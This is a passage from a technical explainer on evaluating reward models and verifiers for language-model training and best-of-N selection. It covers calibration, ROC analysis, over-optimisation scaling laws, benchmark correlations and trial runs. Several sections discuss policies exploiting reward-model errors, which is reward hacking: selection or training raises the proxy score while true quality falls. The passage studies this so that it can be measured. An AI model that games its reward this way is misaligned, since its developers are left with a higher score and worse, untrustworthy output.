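| N | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 8 | 61% | 69% |
| 16 | 58% | 72% |
| 64 | 47% | 83% |
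| No limit | 40% | 90% |

A developer who tested only D, and only with eight candidates, would see a gain of 23 points over a random pick. With 64 candidates, most of that gain disappears.

How well a real reward model selects answers also varies with the kind of task. Iyengar tested the combined score of Weaver, an ensemble of weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, picking the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 candidates gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. A reward model that wins on maths dev tasks may therefore select poorly on science questions.

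Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared best-of-32, where the reward model picks the answer it scores highest, with a majority vote over the same 32 answers. On AIME 2025, the vote got 66.6% and the reward model 60.8%. The researchers attribute such results to confident wrong answers, which become more common as the number of candidates grows. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap is fewer than two problems, and the reported intervals of about half a point cover only the random draws of candidates. The vote also won on AIME 2024 and a third maths benchmark, while the two methods were nearly level on GPQA.

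Combining votes with scores did better than either alone. One method that Montgomery and colleagues tested averages the scores of all candidates with the same answer and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

average score − 0.5 · ln N / (number of candidates with this answer + 1)

For N = 32, the score of an answer that only one candidate gives drops from 0.95 to 0.08, while the average score of an answer that 15 candidates share drops only from 0.70 to 0.59. This method reached 69.1% on the 2025 problems. But Kim and colleagues found that a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of matching answers, made a public process reward model worse at best-of-64 on all five of their maths benchmarks. A developer should therefore test the vote and the combined methods on the same dev tasks as best-of-N.

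### Which part of the ROC curve matters

A *ROC curve* plots a verifier's TPR against its FPR as the acceptance threshold changes. It starts at (0, 0), where the verifier accepts nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it accepts everything. AUC is the area under the whole curve, but the ceiling for accepted candidates depends on a single point:

odds of success at the ceiling = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

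TPR / FPR is the slope of a straight line from (0, 0) to that point. When the system picks the highest of a very large number of scores, the relevant slope is the curve's slope at (0, 0). This slope is about 14.7 for reward model E but about 1.1 for D, so a top score from D is almost no evidence of correctness.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a candidate, a method that Dorner and colleagues had studied earlier the same year. The system needs 1/s candidates on average. If it may sample as long as it likes, its success rate is below that of a perfect verifier by

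(1 − p) · (1 − (p/s) · J)

J is Youden's index, TPR − FPR. For the verifier with p = 0.1, J = 0.8 and s = 0.18, the loss is 0.9 × (1 − 0.44) = 0.50, which agrees with the 50% ceiling above. But J alone doesn't determine the result:

| TPR | FPR | J | Success rate | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 36% | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 12.5 |

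A stricter threshold usually improves accuracy but requires more candidates. If the number of candidates is fixed, it can also leave the system with nothing to submit. Iyengar tested this with a coding agent on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, submitting only patches that scored above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no others. The best fixed threshold rose with the number of attempts, from none with one attempt to a lenient one with two and a stricter one with four or more. With at least two attempts, picking the highest-scored patch beat every fixed threshold.

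Pooling over tasks inflates both the ROC curve and the AUC. On these issues, the pooled AUC was 0.79 and the within-task AUC was 0.75.

### Calibrated scores with an overconfident winner

Scores that are calibrated over all candidates can still overstate the winner's chance of success, as an earlier example showed, and the problem can grow with N. Suppose a policy always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half. On solvable tasks, a candidate scores 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 otherwise. On unsolvable tasks, it scores 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0.1 otherwise. Both scores are calibrated. For example, of the candidates that score 0.9,

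(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

are correct. Now take the best of 32. A solvable task almost certainly has a candidate that scores 0.9, but so does an unsolvable one with probability 1 − 0.9^32 = 0.966. A winner that scores 0.9 is therefore correct with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.966) = 51%

For best-of-4, the figure is 74%. The reward model is the same, but each extra candidate makes an unsolvable task more likely to produce a misleading score.

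The problem is visible in the task's other scores. An unsolvable task has about three scores of 0.9 among its 32, while a solvable one has about 29. Each 0.9 multiplies the odds that the task is solvable by 9, and each 0.1 divides them by 9. If one of four candidates scores 0.9 and the other three score 0.1, the odds are 9 / 9³ = 1/81, so the winner has only a 1.2% chance of being correct.

The winner's score is reliable under a stronger condition, which is calibration given all the scores for the task:

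P(candidate i succeeds | s₁, s₂, ..., s_N) = s_i for every i

The scores determine the winner, apart from random tie-breaking. So if this condition holds, winners with a score of 0.9 succeed 90% of the time, and the best-of-N success rate equals the average winning score. The developer can quickly compare these two numbers on a dev set. In the example, the average winning score for N = 32 is 0.89, but only 50% of winners succeed. The comparison can miss errors that cancel out, so the developer should also draw a reliability diagram for the winners.

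The easiest correction is to fit a calibration map to the winners alone. In the example, this map changes a score of 0.9 to 0.74 for N = 4 and to 0.51 for N = 32, so each N needs its own map. Each dev task also provides only one labelled winner for fitting the map, and the map gives a winner that scores 0.9 the same calibrated value whether its task has three scores of 0.9 or 29.

### A verifier that scores candidates together

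Kim and colleagues built a verifier that can use this information, the Multi-Sequence Verifier (MSV). It takes the policy's internal representations of the final answers in all N candidates and predicts whether each answer is correct. MSV is a single transformer layer, the standard building block of a language model, and it combines three views of the data. In the first, each answer can draw on every other answer. In the second, it can draw only on its own candidate, and in the third, only on candidates with a mathematically equivalent answer. MSV also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer. It then averages the log-odds of equivalent answers, since they must all be right or all be wrong.

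Kim and colleagues train MSV on log loss and base each prediction on the whole set of candidates. That set also determines all the other scores, so a model that minimized the loss perfectly would satisfy the stronger condition.

The main experiments used a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters as the policy. Kim and colleagues trained MSV on 64 candidates for each of 224 maths problems and compared it with verifiers that score each candidate separately, with and without votes. One of these verifiers was MSV trained on single candidates, which isolates the benefit of reading candidates together.

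| Benchmark | Best rival, best-of-64 | MSV, best-of-64 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75.0% | 76.1% | 1.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.2% | 53.7% | 2.7% |
| AMC12 | 55.2% | 58.7% | 6.2% |
| AIME | 49.0% | 51.0% | 4.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 33.9% | 35.4% | 4.3% |

The largest gain, on AMC12, is the least certain because the set has only 134 problems and MSV leads by about five. The consistency across five benchmarks is better evidence than the result on any one of them. With only four candidates, MSV was no better than the best rival.

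MSV did more than count votes when it read the candidates together. Kim and colleagues took a version of MSV that does not average log-odds, replaced the check for equivalent answers with coin flips, and retrained it. Its best-of-64 accuracy on Omni-MATH fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%, while a simpler verifier that relied on votes fell from 32.1% to 24.6%.

The clearest result on calibration after selection comes from MATH, where the winners' Brier scores worsened for two separate scorers as the number of candidates (N) rose from 4 to 64. The score went from 0.332 to 0.442 for the single-candidate version and from 0.300 to 0.380 for the other. It stayed almost flat for MSV, which scores candidates jointly, at 0.301 and 0.297. Joint scoring did not prevent the problem on AMC12, where MSV's Brier score worsened from 0.348 to 0.410.

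These Brier scores are puzzlingly high. Always predicting MSV's 76% success rate on MATH would score 0.18 by the usual formula, much better than 0.297. The reported scores may add the squared errors for success and failure, which would double them but wouldn't affect the trend with N.

MSV judges 16 finished candidates in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that compares them in writing takes about 130 seconds. A second version scores answers while the policy is still working and stops as soon as one passes a threshold. On MATH, it matched the best accuracy of the separate scorers with less than half as many tokens. The main restriction is that MSV needs the policy's internal representations, which developers usually can't get through a paid API. Kim and colleagues tested it only on maths.

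### When more selection makes answers worse

False acceptances make success level off as the number of candidates grows. *Over-optimisation* is worse, because picking higher scores then lowers true quality, as with reward model D. It also appeared in Kim and colleagues' experiments on OlympiadBench, where the single-candidate version of MSV succeeded on 49% of problems with 16 candidates but only 46% with 64.

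*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was the first to measure the effect systematically. Collecting human judgments at every level of optimisation would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised the proxy score with best-of-N and reinforcement learning while tracking the gold score.

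They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which is the average log of how much more likely the selected outputs are than under the original policy. For best-of-N, this follows from the earlier rule that selection multiplies the probability of a candidate with rank C by N · C^(N−1). The average of ln C over winners is −1/N, so

K = ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

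This is 1.2 for N = 8 and 3.2 for N = 64. The gain in gold score fitted the curve

gain = d · (α − β · d), where d = √K

The coefficient α describes the early improvement and β the damage from over-optimisation. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.96 at N = 32, peaks at 1.00 when d = 2 (about 147 candidates), then falls to 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.38 at N = 1,000,000. Damage from best-of-N can build up slowly because each doubling of N adds less than 0.7 to K. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger policies gained less from selection, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores grew by about as much as it did for small policies.

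The 2022 study found no equally simple rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For a proxy trained on M comparisons, they prove in a simplified model that no selection method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2vM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, and v is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. v reflects how much comparisons on one prompt inform another. If v = 0.001 and M = 300,000, the second term is ln 601 = 6.4. Best-of-N reaches K = 6.4 at about 1,600 candidates, and beyond that the limit on the gain stops rising. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise the limit by only 5%.

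Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold score and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. This supports the shape of the rule, but a developer can't use it to determine which N is safe, because v can't be measured directly. Both studies also treat a larger reward model's scores as the true quality. If the gold and proxy models share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, the gold score can keep rising while real quality falls.

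### Which N and which curve to use

The main plot for a dev test should show best-of-N success for N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the deployed system's N. Forecasting the end of the curve from smaller samples is risky. Iyengar used pilots of two to six attempts per issue to predict the success of the highest-scored patch with up to 16 attempts. The average error was 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for simply extending a power law. Replacing the observed upper tail of the scores with that of a normal distribution turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

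With m candidates per task, a developer can calculate the average result over every possible group of N. Sort the candidates from lowest to highest score, and let y_j be the outcome of candidate j. It wins when the other N − 1 members of the group all come from the j − 1 candidates below it, so

best-of-N success = Σ y_j · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. If four candidates have outcomes 0, 1, 1, 0 in order of score, candidates 2, 3 and 4 win one, two and three of the six possible pairs. Best-of-2 success is therefore 3/6, while best-of-4 success is 0. When m equals N, each task contributes only one group at the right-hand end of the curve, so it helps to have more candidates than the deployed system will use.

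This calculation needs a label for every candidate. If people have to supply the labels, the developer can instead take the candidates in the order they were generated and label only the reward model's top-scoring candidate among the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Each doubling changes the top-scoring candidate half the time, so each reward model needs an average of four labels per task instead of 64. The curve is noisier because it uses a single order.

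The same plot should show coverage and, on tasks where different candidates can give the same answer, majority voting. If coverage keeps rising while best-of-N success levels off, the policy is producing correct candidates that the reward model doesn't pick. If coverage is flat too, a better reward model can raise success by at most the remaining gap between the two curves. A reward model whose curve falls before the planned N may still be useful with fewer candidates, but the developer should confirm the smaller N on the test set.

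If the system also reports a probability or abstains, the second plot is the reliability diagram of the winners at the chosen N. Changing N requires a new diagram.

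## Do dev-set scores predict how good a model trained on the reward will be?

A developer can measure best-of-N success directly on dev candidates, but reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the candidates that will matter don't exist yet when the developer chooses a reward model. The only direct test is to train a policy on each reward model and compare the results, which takes a lot of compute. Several research teams have done this for small groups of reward models to find out which less compute-intensive measurements would have predicted the outcome. SWE-RM shows, with two mismatched verifiers, that a good best-of-N result isn't enough to predict how good the trained policy will be.

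### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the first benchmark linked to the results of training. The reward models it compared are now old. PPE contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. It also contains 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers. Each prompt has 32 answers from a single language model, labelled correct or incorrect.

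To find out which metrics predict the result of training, one study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nine times, with a different public reward model each time. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Its top-scored answer was labelled chosen, and an answer of random rank was labelled rejected. The study then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Llama to favour the chosen answers over the rejected ones. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and a few unmodified ones.

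Five of the nine policies beat the starting model's Arena score of 1178. The best reached 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the starting model. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, too close to 1178 to call them worse than the starting model.

The best predictor of these scores was accuracy on the human votes. Frick and colleagues give 0.77 as the benchmark's correlation with the Arena scores, and 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompts. The scores listed in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post on the same benchmark, give these correlations across the nine reward models:

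| Metric | Data | Correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Human votes, hard prompts | 0.71 |
| Agreement with voters on the ranking of 20 chatbots | Human votes, hard prompts | −0.05 |
| Brier score for which of two chatbots ranks higher | Human votes, hard prompts | −0.06 |
| AUC | Labelled answers, five benchmarks | 0.63 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Labelled answers, five benchmarks | 0.60 |
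| Best-of-K performance, K up to 32 | Labelled answers, five benchmarks | 0.59 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B illustrates why the second row is so low. It ranked the 20 chatbots almost exactly as voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it picked the preferred answer in only 56.6% of pairs, the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models, and training on it produced no improvement. A ranking of chatbots averages over many answers, so errors on single answers can cancel out, whereas training uses the score of each answer. This is a reason to prefer accuracy and AUC, which are both computed from pairs of answers. Frick and colleagues rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 before computing AUC, which removes much of the difference between prompts that can inflate a pooled AUC.

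Nine reward models are too few to conclude much more, or to rank AUC, accuracy and best-of-K by the differences in the table. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.22 to 0.95. Removing the reward model with the highest AUC lowers the correlation for AUC from 0.63 to 0.38, and also removing the one with the lowest AUC lowers it to 0.13.

The experiment also favoured accuracy on human votes as a predictor, because the outcome was human votes on the same website and most of the training prompts came from the same pool. DPO favoured it too, because it uses only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. A reward model could therefore affect the policy only through the order in which it ranked answers, not through the size of its scores.

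Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models already near the top of RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores can hide a real relationship or even reverse it by chance. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on the old and new versions agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those they had trained themselves, and they suspect such tuning is the reason.

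### Equal accuracy, different policies

Also in 2024, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human votes with a synthetic experiment. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as its proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy achieved:

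recovered gain = (policy trained on the proxy − starting policy) / (policy trained on the true reward − starting policy)

All three policies are scored with the true reward. If the starting policy scores 1.0, the policy trained on the true reward scores 3.0, and the policy trained on the proxy scores 2.5, the gains over the starting policy are 2.0 and 1.5. The recovered gain is therefore 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, a shortfall of 25%.

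The proxy's accuracy on RewardBench pairs correlated with the recovered gain at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.64 under PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues also ranked the most accurate proxy's policy among the nine. The average of 1/rank was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. A proxy that always came second would score 0.50, and a random pick would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy was much better than guessing but often missed the best proxy, especially for PPO.

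Reward models with similar accuracy could also produce quite different policies. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Reward model F swaps the two worst answers, and reward model G swaps the two best. Each ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 83%. A policy trained until it always gives the top-scored answer reaches a quality of 1 with F but only 0.6 with G.

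Wen and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied the pairs in the accuracy test. The most informative pairs for best-of-N compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further and the later stages of training depend on distinctions among good answers. A dev set with only pass/fail labels can't test whether a reward model prefers an excellent answer to an acceptable one.

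Accuracy would determine the damage from a proxy if its errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and let d be the share of any increase in the proxy score that is real on average. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

An accuracy of 80% gives d = 0.65, and 70% gives d = 0.35. In the experiments, some proxies were far from this curve. Stronger selection almost never lowered the true score when one model was the true reward, but when another was, it lowered the score for nearly every proxy, including some with accuracy similar to that of proxies in the first case. Independent noise can't explain this difference.

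Testing accuracy on answers from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction. The rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. But randomly flipped labels should make a reward model worse everywhere, so the damage would show on any set of answers. Testing on the policy's own answers may matter more for real reward models, which can be good on one policy's answers and poor on another's. Expected calibration error had almost no relation to the recovered gain, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. These reward models all learned from comparisons, so the result is weak evidence about verifiers trained on outcome labels.

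### Strong for selection, flat for training

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict performance in both uses of a reward model.

In the best-of-N test, 113 reward models each picked from 16 answers by Tülu 3 8B SFT, a policy trained on example answers, on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. For 113 models, the 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.91, but many of them share a base model or training data, so the real uncertainty is larger. As with the 40 base models discussed earlier, part of the correlation may also come from separating weak models from strong ones.

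Malik and colleagues ran PPO from the same policy with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Nearly all the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable policy trained with DPO. Reward models that scored below that range gave poor results.

Part of this flatness may come from reporting only the best saved version of the policy for each reward model, chosen across several training settings. If the policy learned to exploit a reward model late in training, the reported score would still be the earlier peak. The finding therefore applies to a developer who saves versions often and can recognize the best one.

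Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than this plateau because they were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu model. Although both models descend from Llama 3.1 8B, training often failed to improve the policy, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not fix this. Results also suffered when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from the one PPO used. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

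It is unclear how general the effect of lineage is. In the PPE experiment, the policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which came from a different model family, reached an Arena score of 1204, while the one trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the policy's own family, reached 1176. The training method may explain why this result differs from the PPO results. The PPE reward models scored the starting policy's answers once, before training, whereas PPO reward models had to score new answers as the policy changed. A reward model may judge new kinds of answer less well if it learned from different data or started from a different model than the policy.

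### How a perfect ranking can teach slowly

The result by Razin and colleagues that a perfect ranking can still teach slowly may explain part of the weak link between accuracy and training. It depends on the *reward variance*, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are on answers the policy is likely to give to the same prompt:

reward variance = ½ · average of (score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)²

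The average is over pairs of answers drawn at random from the policy.

Suppose a policy gives a right answer half the time and a wrong one half the time, apart from one answer in a million that is gibberish. Two reward models use the full range from 0 to 1:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model H | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.000026 |
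| Reward model K | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

H ranks every answer correctly but uses almost its whole range to separate an answer the policy hardly ever gives from the rest. K wrongly scores gibberish above a wrong answer, but it clearly separates the two likely answers.

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, or logit, and the probabilities come from those numbers. One step of training changes the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by about

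step size × 2p(1 − p) × (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

where p is the probability of the right answer. With p = 0.5 and a step size of 1, the gap grows by 0.5 with K and by 0.005 with H. The chance of a right answer rises from 50% to 62% with K, and to 50.1% with H. H needs about 100 times as many steps to get as far, even though it is the more accurate of the two.

Multiplying H's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example. In practice, an algorithm estimates each step from a sample of answers, and the multiplication also magnifies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends.

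Their main theorem covers policies that write an answer token by token, as language models do. For the average true reward to rise by a fixed amount, training needs a time of at least the order of

(average reward variance on the training prompts)^(−1/3)

This is a lower limit, so training can take much longer. H's variance is about 10,000 times smaller than K's. By this formula alone, that would make the limit about 21 times higher, but the actual factor in the example is 100. The theorem assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps. The limit also depends on the length of the answers, the strength of the drift penalty and the network itself.

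A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly. This result requires the simple policy with one logit per answer. It shows only that such reward models exist, not that accurate ones are generally bad for training. The theorem has no counterpart for best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters.

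### What the experiments add

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts with answers from the policy itself from none to all. The other prompts had answers from other models. They made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

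| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the other answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Training on the squeezed reward increased true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the proxies even increased true reward faster than training on the unsqueezed true reward, which has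 a variance of only 0.256.

The negative figure for accuracy on the policy's answers comes from including the squeezed reward, which no developer would build on purpose. This accuracy and the reward variance rank the five trained models in the same order, so a developer choosing among those five could have used either. Accuracy on other models' answers, which public benchmarks measure, ranks them in nearly the reverse order. For ordinary reward models, this experiment is therefore better evidence for testing on the policy's own answers than for ignoring accuracy.

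High variance may not help if the reward model is inaccurate. In another experiment, several policies were trained with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most during training, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise more than with the other models.

In the same experiment, none of the four reward models gave the highest true reward for every starting policy. A third theorem explains how this can happen. Suppose one reward model recognizes only algebraic proofs and another only geometric ones. A policy that always writes algebraic proofs gets the same low score for everything from the second reward model, so it learns nothing from it. A policy that always writes geometric proofs has the same problem with the first, so no single ranking of the reward models is right for both policies. A developer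 who changes the starting policy should therefore repeat the comparison with new candidates, even if the tasks and reward models stay the same.

### Predicting the trained policy without training it

In September 2026, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, proposed a way to preview the result of training on a new reward by combining policies that already exist. It starts from a known formula. If training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best possible policy is

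new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score / β)

Scores in the exponent add up, so the probabilities of policies trained on different rewards multiply. If the new reward is α₁ times one old reward plus α₂ times another, then

new probability ∝ starting probability × (policy 1 / starting)^α₁ × (policy 2 / starting)^α₂

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.10 under the starting policy, 0.20 under policy 1 and 0.05 under policy 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its new value is 0.10 × 2^0.8 × 0.5^0.2 = 0.15, before rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1. PoEM applies the rule to one token at a time, which only approximates the result for whole answers.

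PoEM finds the weights by scoring a small set of answers with the new reward model and fitting a linear regression to the scores. The inputs are the logs of the ratios in the formula, such as ln(policy 1 / starting). Before fitting, PoEM subtracts each prompt's average from both the scores and the inputs. *Coverage* is the share of the variation in scores that the regression explains on held-out answers. If coverage is low, the existing policies have not moved in the direction the new reward favours, and no set of weights can reproduce the new reward's effect.

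PoEM works best when the new reward is a mixture of old ones. When Hamidieh and colleagues mixed rewards for correctness and answer length on maths problems, PoEM predicted the trained policy's accuracy to within 1.3 percentage points and its average answer length to within 15 tokens. For mixtures of learned reward models, the combined policy achieved between 78% and 108% of the reward gain from actual training.

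A developer choosing a reward model is more likely to have one that isn't a mixture. In the test most relevant to that case, Hamidieh and colleagues used PoEM to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from five policies trained on smaller reward models of the same family. PoEM matched the trained policy's reward, and its output probabilities were closer to that policy's than a second training run's were on the same reward model. With nine policies trained on reward models from other developers, PoEM recovered less of the gain.

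They also held out each of 50 policies in turn and predicted it from the rest of its group. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half the gain in reward and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Only 3 of the 23 predictions with high coverage failed, all for policies trained with DPO, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage. For DPO policies, PoEM often reached the right reward with the wrong behaviour, and on mixed rewards it was closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was in only 13 of 32 cases.

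A coverage threshold from one group of policies doesn't necessarily apply to another. In one group, coverage was near zero, yet PoEM still recovered more than half the gain because the reward models largely agreed. Hamidieh and colleagues ran their language experiments on policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so it's unknown how well the method works for large policies or long training runs. All the policies must come from the same starting model, and PoEM has to run all of them to generate each token.

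A more basic problem for choosing a reward model is that most of these tests measured how much of the new reward PoEM recovered, and a policy can get a high reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. A developer would still have to generate answers to dev tasks with the combined policy and label them. Even then, the preview may not reveal a flaw that a policy would eventually exploit during training, because the calibration answers may contain no examples of it.

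### Trial runs or proxy metrics?

A short trial run avoids many of these assumptions. The developer trains the actual policy on each reward model for a limited time, using the planned algorithm, then measures success on dev tasks with outcome labels. The results reflect the effects of accuracy, variance, lineage and the training prompts.

But a short run favours reward models that produce quick gains. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, models trained on proxy rewards were ahead at first, but with longer training their true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Suppose one reward model raises the success rate by 5 points after one pass and by 2 after six, while another raises it by 2 points and then by 8. A one-pass trial would pick the first, which is the right choice if the developer plans to stop after one pass but the wrong one for a run of six.

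Trial runs are also noisy. If repeated runs with the same reward model have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points. Testing on a limited number of tasks adds more error. If the two trained policies have different outcomes on 24% of tasks, a 500-task test has a standard error of 2.2 points. The combined standard error is about 3.0 points, so a 3-point lead in a pair of trial runs is only about one standard error.

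Proxy metrics cost far less, so they are better for the early rounds of a comparison. Within-task accuracy on the policy's own candidates is a reasonable start, and a developer can combine it with the spread of the scores in one number. From the exponential formula above, a small amount of training raises the success rate on a task by about

p(1 − p) × (average score of successes − average score of failures) / β

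where p is the policy's current success rate on that task. If p = 0.3, successes average 0.7, failures average 0.5 and β = 1, the expected gain is 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.042, or about 4 points. For the earlier example with p = 0.5, the formula gives 25 points for K and 0.25 for H. The developer should put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them and average the result over tasks. A reward model with random scores gets about zero however widely they vary, which reward variance alone would miss.

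This number describes only the start of training, so, like the short run, it favours reward models that improve the policy quickly. The developer can use it to cut a list of twenty reward models to two or three, which is few enough to train on each for as long as the final run will last. Saving the policy at several points in these longer runs and labelling its answers at each point shows whether true success keeps rising as the score rises.

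## Does calibration matter when the score is the training reward?

Shum and colleagues argue that a reward model needs good calibration to work as a training reward. They compared two early verifiers that were about equally good at picking patches: best-of-N selection raised the success rate by 4.7 points with verifier A and 4.5 with verifier B. But when they trained a coding agent on each verifier's scores, the agent improved smoothly with A, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its ECE was about a third of B's.

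The collapse is only weak evidence about calibration, because the verifiers also differed in how well they separated successes from failures.

### SWE-RM as a training reward

After building SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues trained an agent that made 16 attempts at each task. Their combined reward adds the verifier's score s, between 0 and 1, to the result of the tests:

reward = 1 + s if the patch passes the tests

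reward = s if it fails

reward = −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

A passing attempt never gets a lower reward than a failing one, and s distinguishes between attempts with the same test result. The agent trained on this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt per task, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone. If the two agents' outcomes differ on 24% of the 500 tasks, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

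They also tested the agents on four other benchmarks, including one trained on the scores of a poorly calibrated verifier:

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

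The last row is 8 to 16 points below the results for SWE-RM alone, which is too much to put down to sampling error. But the appendix shows how differently Shum and colleagues had trained the verifiers:

| Verifier | Training examples | Successes : failures | Policies that produced them | Task sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 2:1 | Mixed | Mixed |
| B | 20,000 | 1:4 | Off-policy | SWE-rebench |
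| Poorly calibrated verifier | 5,000 | 1:2 | Off-policy | SWE-rebench |
| SWE-RM | About 100,000 | 2:1 | Mixed | Mixed |

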